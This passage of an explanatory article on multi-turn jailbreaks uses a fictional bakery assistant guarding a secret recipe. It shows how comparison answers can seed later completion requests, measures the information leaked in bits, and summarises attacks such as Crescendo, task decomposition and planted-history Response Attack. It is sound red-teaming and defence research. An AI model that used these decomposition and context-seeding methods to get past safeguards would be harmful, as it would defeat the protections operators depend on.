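# From comparison to completion: how partial answers can seed a later attack on a language model

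## Comparison questions, completion requests and partial answers

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, and businesses that build products on them add their own rules. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past these limits. Some jailbreaks use a single carefully worded message. Others use two or more linked requests to obtain prohibited help, which researchers call a multi-turn attack. A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply.

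In a simple sequence of this kind, the user first asks the model to compare some options, and the answer shows, perhaps only in passing, which factors make the difference. The user later asks the model to fill in whatever is still missing. Neither message has to look suspicious, and the first answer may be harmless on its own. Whether that answer helps with the second request depends partly on how chat systems handle a conversation.

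### How a chat model reads the conversation so far

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from a company that hosts openly available models, explains that chat models, like the simpler models they grew out of, continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Software labels each message as coming from the user, the assistant or the "system" (the operator's standing instructions), then joins the messages into a single sequence with special markers. With many models, a final marker signals that an assistant reply comes next, and the model continues from there. If a model needs this marker and doesn't get it, it may continue the user's message instead of replying.

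The model keeps no memory between messages. OpenAI explains in its guide to conversation state that each request is independent unless developers send the earlier messages with it or have the service store them. In one example, a request for a joke is followed by a request to explain why "this" is funny, which makes sense only because the joke is sent with it. Anthropic explains in *Using the Messages API* that developers using Claude also normally send the full history every time, although a beta feature lets the server hold a conversation for a short while. Developers can also supply earlier assistant messages that Claude didn't write.

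An answer from the first turn becomes part of the input for every later turn in the same session, meaning one continuous conversation whose earlier messages the model can read. A new session starts without that answer unless the user pastes it in or the service carries it over. The context window is the largest number of tokens a single request can use, counting the conversation, the new reply and any reasoning the model does before replying. Services may therefore shorten the older parts of a very long conversation, and an early answer might remain only as a summary.

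### Refusals and filters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, distinguishes the safeguards that developers build into a model from those that deployers put around it. Developers build in refusals by training the model to decline certain requests. A refusal is therefore ordinary text, written by the same model that would otherwise have written the answer. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models known as classifiers, that check what the user has sent (input filters) or what the model has written (output filters). Some output filters check the text while the model is still writing it.

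Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three outcomes that developers can tell apart. If Claude declines, the refusal arrives as a normal reply. If the input fails a validation check, the developer gets an error code. If a classifier detects a policy violation while the reply is streaming, the reply stops and is labelled as a system refusal. After this third outcome, the developer has to remove or reword the turn that caused it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, because the same history is sent again with the next message.

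These safeguards have different weaknesses. A trained refusal can in principle take the whole conversation into account, because the model has all of it as input. But refusal is a learned tendency, and its strength varies a good deal from model to model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests that sought help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also uses classifiers and after-the-fact detection of misuse.

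A filter can judge only the text it is given, which has traditionally been very little. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-turn attacks, the usual guard model classifies one prompt or one response, and even a guard model that receives the full history ignores the order of events. Filters that check prompts and responses separately can still be effective. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which did this using a written set of rules, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic later replaced them with a single filter that reads each output together with its input, because a reply that looks harmless by itself may be easy to recognise as harmful when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer system, describes this as judging responses in their "full conversational context". Some newer defences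 also try to follow a request as it develops over many turns.

### Four terms and a bakery

In a comparison question, a person asks how options differ, which is better, or which factors determine the choice. In a completion request, the person asks for the parts missing from an outline, a list or an earlier answer. A partial answer contains some, but not all, of the information the person needs to reach a goal. It becomes a scaffold if the person uses it as the structure for a later request.

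The last two terms describe how an answer relates to someone's purpose. The same paragraph about bread is a complete answer for a curious customer and a partial one for a competitor. It becomes a scaffold only when someone builds on it, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether it is one.

Take a fictional bakery with one famous loaf. The bakery has put an assistant on its website to answer questions about bread, and the owner has instructed it to keep the recipe for the house loaf secret. That recipe is a card with six settings: flour blend, water, salt, proving time (how long the dough rises), oven temperature and steam. As it happens, exactly two of them matter, proving time and steam. Each of these two has eight possible values, of which one is correct. With both at the correct value, the loaf gets its crackling crust. If either is wrong, it doesn't. The other four settings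 have no effect on the crust at all. (Real bread is less forgiving.)

A visitor wants to copy the loaf and asks for the recipe. The assistant declines, as instructed. The visitor then asks why the house loaf has a better crust than the plain white loaf on the next shelf. The assistant replies that the difference comes from proving time and steam, not from flour, water, salt or oven temperature. The reply contains no values, and someone behind the counter might well have said the same, but the visitor can now cross out four of the six lines on the card.

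After discussing other things, the visitor returns to the house loaf and asks the assistant for the values of the two settings it mentioned earlier. This completion request never uses the word "recipe" and is much smaller than the request the assistant refused at the start. If the assistant gives both values, the visitor has everything that matters about the loaf. If it refuses, the recipe stays incomplete, but the visitor still knows which two settings to experiment with at home.

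The bakery example is deliberately simple. It has so few settings and values that we can count exactly how much each answer reveals, which is seldom possible with real requests.

### What a comparison can disclose

"Which is better?" and "Why is it better?" are both comparison questions, but their answers can reveal very different amounts. A bare verdict reveals the least. In one of the sample conversations Hugging Face uses to show how to prepare training data, the user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the whole reply is that the sun is, with nothing about what makes it bigger or by how much. In the bakery, the equivalent would be to say only that the house loaf has the better crust.

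An answer can also name the relevant factors, as the assistant did when it mentioned proving time and steam. The visitor didn't learn the value of either setting, but did learn which settings to ask about. Ruling out the other four settings also helped the visitor. If the assistant had said only that proving time "plays a part", the visitor would have known to ask about it but would still have had to consider the other five settings.

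Third, an answer can disclose the direction or size of an effect. Suppose the bakery prints the recipe for its plain loaf on the bag. If the assistant says that the house loaf proves for longer, the visitor can rule out the plain loaf's proving time and every shorter one. If it says "much longer", the visitor may also be able to rule out the next one or two longer times. A remark about direction can therefore help reveal the value even when the assistant never states a number. How much it reveals depends on what the visitor already knows. Someone who has never seen the plain recipe learns little from hearing that the house loaf takes longer.

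In practice the boundaries between these disclosures are not firm, and verdicts can add up. Suppose the visitor describes two loaves that differ only in their amount of salt and asks which would have the better crust. The verdict "neither" strongly suggests that salt doesn't affect the crust, and a few more questions like this could reveal as much as the explanation the assistant never gave. A user may also want only a verdict and get the reasons as well, since chat models often explain a choice without being asked. An operator who wants to know what a comparison has disclosed therefore has to look at the model's answer, not just the question.

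### Why the same question is usually ordinary

Teachers often ask comparison questions because contrasting two cases is a good way to find out which features matter, so such a question is not suspicious in itself. An apprentice baker with one good loaf and one flat one might ask what made the difference, and then ask for help filling in the blanks on a worksheet. The apprentice takes the same two steps as the visitor, in the same order, but only to learn to bake.

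Similarly, a café owner choosing between two ovens wants to know which differences justify the higher price. If a sales assistant says that steam control and capacity are the differences to consider, the owner will probably ask for the figures on both. It would be odd for the assistant to refuse to give them after explaining what to look for.

Troubleshooting often consists entirely of comparison. If one oven bakes evenly and another of the same model burns the bottom of every loaf, a technician looks for the setting that differs between them, and then for its correct value. The technician needs to know which setting is wrong, and usually whether it is too high or too low, so a bare verdict that the first oven is better would be useless.

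The visitor to the bakery's website differs from the others because the owner wants to protect the missing values. The wording of the question and the order of the two steps could be the same in all of these cases. A safeguard that blocked comparisons, or every follow-up asking for a detail, would stop the visitor, but it would also block the apprentice, the café owner and the technician. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one of the continuing difficulties in training a model to behave well is that a response can help in one context and do harm in another. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports improvements in cases in which the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". It also lists fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests as an improvement.

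### From early multi-turn attacks to Crescendo

Researchers were describing multi-turn attacks by about 2023, and gradual escalation became widely known in April 2024 through work at Microsoft. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presented Crescendo, an attack that opens with a general question and moves towards a prohibited goal in small steps, each referring back to the model's own replies. In manual tests, it succeeded on nearly every task against the leading chat systems of the time, and an automated version outperformed earlier methods by 29 to 61% on GPT-4. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) reports that safety training now lets models reliably refuse direct harmful requests, but that the same requests still succeed "far too often" when spread over a conversation.

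Most of this research covers broader classes of attack than a comparison followed by a completion request. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and sorted them into four overlapping groups: attacks that build up the dialogue step by step, revise their strategy as they go, explore several branches of a conversation, or split the goal across separate sessions. The closest match is in the first group. The review calls it task decomposition, where an attacker breaks a prohibited goal into harmless-looking questions and somebody, or the model itself, combines the answers. The bakery visitor's two requests would fit that description, but so would many sequences with no comparison in them, and a high success rate for the class as a whole could come mainly from those.

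## Two ways an earlier answer can help a later request

When the bakery visitor comes back for the two missing values, the assistant's earlier answer can help in two ways. Through the information route, the visitor knows what to ask for because they remember the answer or kept notes on it. Through the context route, the answer is still in the model's input, so a further reply with the details may seem only consistent with the earlier explanation of the crust.

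A visitor who stays in the same session has both the knowledge and the conversation, so the two routes usually operate together. They are still worth separating because a safeguard can block one but not the other. If the bakery deleted the conversation after every reply, the model would no longer receive its earlier replies, but the visitor would still know about proving time and steam.

### The information route

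A person keeps what they have learned when they start a new session. The visitor can close the website, return a week later and ask for the house loaf's proving time and steam setting in the first message. Nothing in the model's input connects this message with the earlier comparison. The visitor can also ask another company's chatbot or a retired baker.

Knowing what to ask makes the request more accurate as well as smaller. Someone who knew that two of the six settings mattered, but not which two, would have to pick the one correct pair out of fifteen.

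Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, built an automated attacker that works this way. A smaller model asks a larger, better-informed one a series of questions, each of which makes sense on its own, and keeps notes on the answers. It uses the notes to choose its next questions and finally to answer the original prohibited question. The larger model never needs to see its own earlier replies, because the smaller model keeps the information in its notes. The researchers measured success by how much the attacker's belief in the correct answer rose. Although the attacker could ask any useful question, not only comparisons, the experiment shows that the information route can work without a shared conversation.

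### The context route

The context route doesn't require the person asking to have learned anything. If the text the model is continuing includes an explanation of how proving time and steam produce the crust, a reply giving the two values fits that text better than a refusal does. Li and colleagues' review of multi-turn attacks describes later requests as inheriting the "apparent legitimacy" of earlier turns.

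Experiments on harmless questions show that a model's earlier words influence its later ones. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then to give a final answer. In between, the models received either advice that supposedly came from another model or no advice. In half the conditions the first answer stayed visible, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with a placeholder. Gemma 3 12B, the Google model they studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The model never changed a visible answer unless the advice went against it.

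In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in real conversations. In one of their examples, a user had received code for one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. Without being asked, the model carried over a setting that belonged to the first method, which put a bug in the new code. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote the code correctly.

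Neither experiment involved a secret. Sticking to a guess about a city's latitude is rather different from giving away a recipe, and one can't infer the size of one effect from the other. It is also unclear how much depends on the earlier words being the model's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) hints that authorship matters, since all ten models it tested as judges gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. But rating text is also a different task from deciding whether to disclose something.

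The same consistency could work against the visitor. The conversation with the bakery began with a refusal, and if earlier replies make similar replies more likely, that refusal might make another more likely. Even on ordinary tasks, earlier replies can help or hurt. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that blanking out a model's earlier replies improved some conversations and made others worse.

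*Bad Likert Judge*, a report published at the end of 2024 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a model could generate unsafe content after being given an evaluation task, a sequence somewhat like the visitor's. The researchers compared this sequence with asking for the content directly, which cannot distinguish between the two routes.

### A two-by-two test

A tester can separate the two effects by keeping or removing the learned facts and the conversation independently. The visitor can't forget the answer on demand, so the tester brings in a friend who wants the same crust but hasn't read the assistant's explanation. Removing the conversation is easier, since either of them can open a new session.

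| | Conversation kept | Conversation removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned facts kept** | The visitor continues in the same session | The visitor asks in a new session |
| **Learned facts removed** | The friend takes over the visitor's session without reading it | The friend asks in a new session |

The visitor asks for the house loaf's proving time and steam setting. The friend, who can't name those settings, asks for the values of whichever settings give the house loaf its crust. Each uses the same words in both sessions. A run succeeds if the assistant gives both correct values.

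The friend in the new session has neither the facts nor the conversation, so the friend's result is the baseline. If the assistant gives the friend both values, the comparison wasn't needed, because the bakery's assistant doesn't keep the values secret. The other three results are informative only if they are better than this baseline.

If the visitor succeeds in a new session and the friend doesn't, the information route is enough by itself. Both sessions start empty, so the difference must come from what the visitor learned. If instead the friend succeeds in the visitor's old session but fails in a new one, the context route is enough, because the friend asked the same vague question both times and only the preceding text changed.

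If only the visitor who stays in the original session succeeds, then neither route is enough alone. The assistant gives the values only when someone names the right settings and the question follows from the assistant's own explanation. If the visitor fails even in that session, the earlier answer wasn't enough to obtain the values. If either the facts or the conversation is enough alone, we can't tell from the original session which one led the assistant to give the values.

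Models can answer the same message differently each time, so a real test would need many runs of each combination. In an invented example, the friend succeeds in 5% of new sessions and 20% of continued ones, while the visitor succeeds in 35% of new sessions and 60% of continued ones. The facts alone add 30 percentage points to the 5% baseline, and the conversation alone adds 15. If the two effects only added up, the visitor would succeed in 50% of continued sessions. The other 10 points come from having both at once.

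The table compares the visitor's narrow question with the friend's vague one, but an assistant may be more willing to answer any narrow question. To test this, a third person could ask in a new session for two settings chosen at random, such as salt and flour. If the assistant reveals those values just as readily, the visitor's knowledge didn't make the assistant more willing to answer and only helped the visitor choose which values to ask for.

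Opening a new session also doesn't always remove the conversation. Some services keep memories of a user between sessions, and Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns that an attacker can plant memories that still influence a system after the original context is gone. A tester has to switch such features off, or the column for removed conversations will include some that were only partly removed. A new session also removes the refusal at the start of the visitor's conversation along with the helpful comparison, so a tester who wants to know what the comparison contributed should also try deleting only the exchange that contains it.

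### How the pattern differs from similar attacks

Gradual escalation relies mainly on the context route. In an attack such as Crescendo, the attacker may know from the start what to ask for and use the earlier turns to make the request acceptable. A visitor using this approach might chat about bread in general, then crusts, then the house loaf, and learn nothing new. Removing the conversation should therefore reduce success considerably, while removing learned facts should make little difference. However, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that the later requests often work without the earlier ones. The earlier requests may still have helped the attacker discover what to ask, so some apparent escalation may be the information route.

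Task decomposition can also use questions that succeed or fail independently. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that GPT-5 answered 48.3% of such sub-questions, but only about 1% of the original questions when asked them directly.

In the bakery, this would mean asking about each of the six settings in a separate session. The visitor could write the questions in advance and send them in any order, or all at once. No question's wording depends on another's answer, so neither learned facts nor a shared conversation should change the results. The comparison, however, must come before the completion request, because the visitor can't ask for "the two settings" before finding out what they are. Glukhov and colleagues' attacker combines the two patterns by splitting the task into self-contained questions and using the earlier answers to choose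 the later ones.

A simpler method is to repeat the same request, perhaps with small changes, until the assistant complies. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An assistant that reveals the recipe only 5% of the time would reveal it at least once in twenty attempts about 64% of the time, with no help from any earlier answer. Real attempts are rarely independent, and persistence sometimes gains little. In tests by Li and colleagues for their review, direct requests succeeded for 12% of goals on GPT-4o, and retrying after refusals raised this only to 18%. Even so, each combination in the two-by-two test needs the same number of attempts. Otherwise the visitor might appear to benefit from the conversation when they only had more tries.

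The last of these related attacks uses an invented conversation history, which an attacker with developer-level access can supply. According to Microsoft (2025), systems that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are not vulnerable to this. An attacker who invents the earlier answer learns nothing from it, so it can help only through the context route. A bakery visitor forging the assistant's explanation would first have to know or guess which two settings to put in it.

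Miao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Response Attack*, found average success rates across eight models of 89.1% with an incomplete earlier answer in the history and 94.8% with a full one. They supplied the earlier answer themselves, using text from a different model. The study is therefore evidence about the context route and doesn't show that a model would provide the scaffold itself. The bakery visitor first needs the assistant to explain the crust, a step this experiment skips.

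The averages are also high partly because the researchers counted a goal as achieved if any of up to three prepared conversations worked. In a separate analysis with one conversation per goal, the averages were 73.3% with the incomplete answer and 78.8% with the full one. They fell to 48.5% when Miao and colleagues removed both the earlier answer and the follow-up request, leaving only the opening message. Because both were removed, the difference of roughly 25 to 30 points can't be attributed to the earlier answer alone. Isolating its effect would require keeping the follow-up and removing only the answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were from 2024 and early 2025, and the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

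In this attack at least, most of the effect seems to have come from what the text contained rather than from whether it looked like the model's own words. With the full answer in place, removing the labels that showed who had written each message lowered average success only from about 79% to 75%.

### Hard cases

Suppose a sign in the bakery's window says that the secret of the crust is a long proving time and plenty of steam. A visitor who has read the sign learns nothing when the assistant says the same, so the answer doesn't help through the information route. It may still make the next request easier through the context route because, unlike the sign, the answer is part of the conversation.

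The same answer is new to a visitor who walked past the sign without reading it. Whether it counts as help depends on the baseline. Glukhov and colleagues compare what a particular attacker believes before and after the exchange, so their measure would count what this visitor learned. Brown and colleagues instead measure "misuse uplift", the improvement over what an attacker could get from a weaker model without safeguards. If such a model could supply the information on the sign, the assistant's answer provides no uplift, whether or not the visitor had read the sign. The first baseline is suited to assessing how an answer helped one person, while the second is better for deciding whether withholding the answer would have protected anything.

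A follow-up may also ignore the first answer. After hearing that oven temperature doesn't affect the crust, the visitor might still ask for the house loaf's oven temperature, perhaps because the oven at home runs hot. The visitor hasn't used what the comparison revealed, so the answer hasn't become a scaffold, even though the exchange looks like a comparison followed by a request for a missing detail. Such requests are common. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of the user messages in their sample of real multi-turn conversations could be answered without looking at anything earlier. So the order of two messages is weak evidence that one depends on the other. The earlier answer could still influence the reply, since the model receives it whether or not the visitor refers to it. Such a request is easy to test because it makes just as much sense in a new session.

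The comparison could also be wrong. If the assistant mistakenly credits the crust to flour and salt, a visitor who believes it will ask for two useless values and may be worse off than before. The context route doesn't depend on the explanation being true in the same way. A false explanation might still make the assistant more likely to discuss the house loaf, and someone who then asked about steam for another reason could benefit. A tester could therefore also separate the routes by planting a false first answer.

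Finally, the visitor might open a new session and paste in the assistant's old explanation. The model then receives the same words, but in a user message. This case doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table, and Miao and colleagues' result with the labels removed suggests that the pasted text could keep much of its effect. A service that shortens old conversations produces a similar case. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved the quality of later answers, and one sentence is enough to say that the crust depends on proving time and steam.

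## Measuring what a sequence of answers gives away

A filter scanning for the secret recipe would find nothing in the assistant's explanation of the crust, but the explanation still helps the visitor. To measure how much it helps, a tester has to consider both what the attacker knows and what the model wrote. Glukhov and colleagues designed their measure to do this.

### Security and inferential adversaries

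Their method starts from two definitions of success. Under the first, a security adversary succeeds only if the model gives a prohibited reply. Each request has a set of prohibited replies, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 otherwise. Most jailbreak tests use this definition, and testers usually report the share of goals that score 1 as the attack success rate.

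An inferential adversary succeeds by learning a prohibited fact, even if each reply is permitted on its own. The score measures leakage across everything the attacker has read, and it rises as the attacker becomes more confident in the correct prohibited answer.

The two definitions can give different results for the same conversation. Suppose the bakery's owner defines a prohibited output as a full recipe card with all six settings. The comparison scores 0, and so does the completion request, even if the assistant gives both values, because two values aren't a full card. In that case, the security adversary has failed at every step, but the visitor can bake the loaf. The owner could prohibit any mention of the proving time or steam values, but the explanation that named those two settings would still be allowed. Conversely, if the assistant complies by inventing a complete card with the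 wrong values, a judge looking for a recipe will record a success, although the visitor has learned nothing useful.

Real models show a similar gap. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for such a number. Their replies to unrelated, harmless requests still varied with the secret, although a judge who only read the text would have found no leak. For two of the models, this variation was enough to recover two-digit secrets every time.

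The right definition depends on where the harm lies. If someone wants a model to write a threatening letter, the letter itself is the harm, so it makes sense to judge the output. But a recipe harms its owner because of what a competitor learns from it.

### The leakage formula

Let *p*<sub>before</sub> be the attacker's belief in the correct answer before the exchange, as a probability between 0 and 1, and *p*<sub>after</sub> the same belief afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define leakage as

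leakage = *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Learning one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

The logarithm alone is a standard measure of information. The researchers multiply it by the final belief because the logarithm depends only on the ratio between the two beliefs. In their example, one attacker goes from 10% to 90% and another from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, which is 3.17 bits, but the first attacker is now fairly sure of the answer and the second is still almost certain to get it wrong. With the weighting, the first exchange leaks 2.85 bits and the second 0.03. The researchers also considered comparing the attacker's accuracy before and after, but accuracy doesn't change when an attacker who already favoured the right answer becomes much surer of it.

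Because of the weighting, misleading replies barely lower the leakage score. If a reply cuts an attacker's belief in the correct answer from 50% to 25%, leakage is −0.25 bits. If a more convincing falsehood cuts it to zero, leakage is 0, the same as if the attacker had learned nothing. An average over many questions therefore gives a model little credit for misleading the attacker.

### The bakery recipe in bits

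The question of which two settings matter and what their values are has 15 × 64 = 960 possible answers, because there are 15 possible pairs of settings and 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of values for each pair. A visitor who knows how the puzzle is built but nothing about the loaf considers all 960 equally likely.

| What the visitor learns | Possibilities left | Unweighted information | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
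| Which two settings matter | 64 | 3.91 bits | 0.06 bits |
| The two values, in the order they appear on the card | 15 | 6 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Both | 1 | 9.91 bits | 9.91 bits |

In the first row, belief rises from 1/960 to 1/64. The ratio is 15, its base-2 logarithm is 3.91, and multiplying that by 1/64 gives 0.06. In the second row, a visitor has overheard "four, then seven" without knowing which lines of the card the numbers belong to. Belief rises from 1/960 to 1/15. The ratio is 64, its logarithm is 6, and multiplying that by 1/15 gives 0.40.

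Unweighted information adds up (3.91 + 6 = 9.91), but leakage doesn't. Measured separately, with each fact as the only thing the visitor knows, the two facts leak a total of 0.46 bits, about a twentieth of what they leak together.

Scoring the conversation one turn at a time doesn't solve this. The comparison leaks 0.06 bits, and the completion then takes the visitor from a probability of 1/64 to certainty, which is 6 bits. These scores add up to 6.06 bits, leaving 3.85 bits of the total unattributed to either turn. A tester who scored each reply separately would conclude that the comparison was almost harmless and that the completion caused nearly all the harm. The weighted formula is suitable for judging an attacker's final position, but unweighted information is better for measuring how much each reply contributed.

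### Verdicts and explanations

A reply with only two possible outcomes carries at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum only if both outcomes are equally likely. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the general rule that something with *K* possible values holds at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. Suppose the visitor asks whether salt affects the crust and the assistant replies only yes or no. Salt belongs to 5 of the 15 possible pairs, so "yes" has a probability of one third, and the reply carries 0.92 bits on average. The assistant's one-sentence explanation revealed the pair at once, whereas the visitor would need at least four yes-or-no replies to be sure of finding the pair and at least ten for the whole recipe.

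If "neither" is also a possible verdict, there are three outcomes and the limit rises to 1.58 bits. A verdict gives away nothing if the visitor already knows it. For example, the visitor came because the house loaf has a better crust than the plain loaf, so hearing that it does adds no information.

The one-bit limit applies to the average, and a particular verdict can exceed it. "Yes, salt matters" would leave 5 of the 15 pairs, a gain of 1.58 bits, while "no" would leave 10, a gain of 0.58. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, distinguish between the average leakage over all possible runs and the leakage of a single run. The average is useful to someone deciding whether to put a system into service. A program that monitors a live conversation and decides whether to let it continue needs a measure of what that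 particular run has revealed.

The only limit on what an explanation can give away is the size of the secret. Across seven models and three kinds of attack, Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who saw only the models' answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen.

### What the pair is worth to a baker

The comparison doesn't improve the visitor's chance of making good bread with a random guess. A baker who fills in all six lines of the card at random gets the two that matter, proving time and steam, right with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. A baker who knows that only those two matter, but still chooses their values at random, has the same chance, because wrong values on the other four lines do no harm.

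Systematic experiments don't change this. Someone who knows the pair can try all 64 combinations. Someone who doesn't can still plan 64 loaves that cover all 64 combinations of every pair of settings, using what statisticians call an orthogonal array. Knowing the pair makes the experiments much easier to plan but doesn't reduce the number of loaves.

Knowing the values without the pair, however, is very useful. The baker can write the first value on the top three lines of the card and the second on the bottom three. This loaf works whenever one important setting is in the top half and the other is in the bottom half, which is true of 9 of the 15 pairs. If the two values are the same, it always works. Overhearing one remark therefore raises the chance of a good loaf from under 2% to at least 60%. A competitor may care only about the crust, but the secret in the table also includes which settings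 are responsible for it, so the values leak only 0.40 bits there.

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets. Researchers in this field deal with this problem by letting the analyst choose what the attacker wants. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) defines *g*-vulnerability as the attacker's maximum expected gain, where *g* is a function that assigns a value to each possible outcome. If a working loaf is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the visitor's expected gain is 1/64 both before and after the comparison, so the comparison alone leaks nothing.

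The comparison helps mainly by directing the next question. Suppose the assistant will reveal the values of any two settings before it starts refusing. A visitor who knows which two settings matter asks for those and always gets a working recipe. A visitor who doesn't know must pick two at random and guess any important value still missing. The random pick includes both important settings in 1 case out of 15 and exactly one in 8 out of 15, so the recipe works about 14% of the time. The comparison therefore raises the chance of a working recipe from 14% to 100%, though it doesn't directly improve any loaf. It would make no difference if the assistant refused to give any values or gave all six.

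### A bound for several answers

An owner might set a limit on what each reply can leak and hope that this also limits the whole conversation. Glukhov and colleagues derived a bound for this. Let ε be the most that any single reply may leak on average, whatever the attacker asks and whichever belief the attacker starts with, out of a set of starting beliefs that the owner has chosen. For *k* replies, the highest expected leakage *L*<sub>*k*</sub> satisfies

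*L*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *k*ε + Σ<sub>*j*=2…*k*</sub> *I*(*r*<sub>*j*</sub> ; *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*j*−1</sub> | *s*)

Here *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the *j*th question with its reply, and *s* is the secret the attacker is trying to infer. The total is at most *k* times the limit for one reply, plus a dependence term, which measures how closely each reply is tied to the earlier ones beyond what the secret explains. If the assistant always answers truthfully from the card, the secret fixes every reply, so the dependence term is zero and the limit for *k* replies is *k*ε.

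In this rule, ε has to hold for every starting belief in the set. The bakery's two single scores, 0.06 and 0.40, apply only to a visitor who starts with nothing, which is why twice the larger score falls far short of 9.91. A baker who already knows the pair gains 6 bits from the two values. If the set includes this baker, ε must be at least 6, so 2ε is at least 12, which covers 9.91. An owner who wants protection against a sequence of replies therefore has to assess each one as if the attacker already had the rest of the recipe. This standard is strict, and the researchers' own method of meeting it, withholding replies at random, also makes the model less useful to everyone else.

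The dependence term matters when replies share something besides the secret. Suppose the assistant disguises the proving time by moving it a random number of places along the list of eight values, and later reveals that number. Neither reply is informative by itself, but together they give the proving time exactly. All 3 bits of that information come from the dependence term.

Dependence between answers can also protect a secret. According to *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker can learn more by averaging independently randomised answers, but answers derived from a single earlier release reveal nothing beyond that release, however often the attacker asks. The bound still grows with each derived answer because it is only an upper limit on what the answers reveal.

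The bound also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance and that the defence doesn't use the history. The bakery visitor chooses the second question after reading the first answer, and most of the comparison's value lies in that choice. Kaneko and Baldwin give a different bound that allows for questions chosen this way. An attacker who accepts a failure probability of δ needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) / *I*<sub>max</sub> queries, where *I*<sub>max</sub> is the most information one query can reveal, so halving the leakage per query doubles the minimum number of queries. In their experiments, attacks that adapted to earlier replies followed this relationship closely. Attacks that didn't adapt needed far more queries because they couldn't make full use of what the replies revealed. For jailbreaks, though, the bound measures only information about whether the attack succeeds, not how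 much of a recipe the replies have revealed.

### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on models that are now old. As the attacker, they used a small model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, to try to extract knowledge from a much larger one, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept only the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. They also filtered the large model's inputs and outputs, so the attacker could not simply ask the original question.

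The small model asked six questions, in two rounds of three. The researchers measured its belief by the probabilities it gave the answer options, once before the attack and once with its notes in the prompt. They excluded questions on which it was already nearly certain. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model complies.

| Attacking model and subject | Leakage with sub-questions | Leakage with the jailbreak | *p*-value |
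|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Llama, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Sub-questions leaked more information than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, Mistral on chemistry. The filters also flagged the sub-questions less often. With Mistral on chemistry, they raised 0.30 flags per attack for the sub-questions and 2.07 for the jailbreak.

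The jailbreak was at some disadvantage because it had to get past the filter and also obtain a clear answer to a question the filter was meant to block. The researchers suggest that these conflicting aims explain part of the difference. The reported values are also hard to interpret because the researchers didn't state the base of their logarithm. An attacker who starts at 25% on a four-option question and ends up certain has gained 2 bits, or 1.39 in natural logarithms. An average of 0.95 is a large part of that gain in either unit.

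The 2025 version by Glukhov and colleagues was considerably larger, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, four target models and three attackers. Sub-questions again leaked more than the jailbreak on average. One target had gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge, which had reduced its WMDP score from 66% to 38%. The attack maintained its performance even against this model. The researchers also confirmed that the attacks changed answers as well as confidence by counting how often an attacker's wrong answer became right.

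These results don't isolate how much comparisons contribute, but they show that a sequence of answers can leak a measurable amount of information even when filters check every question and reply.

### What multiple choice changes

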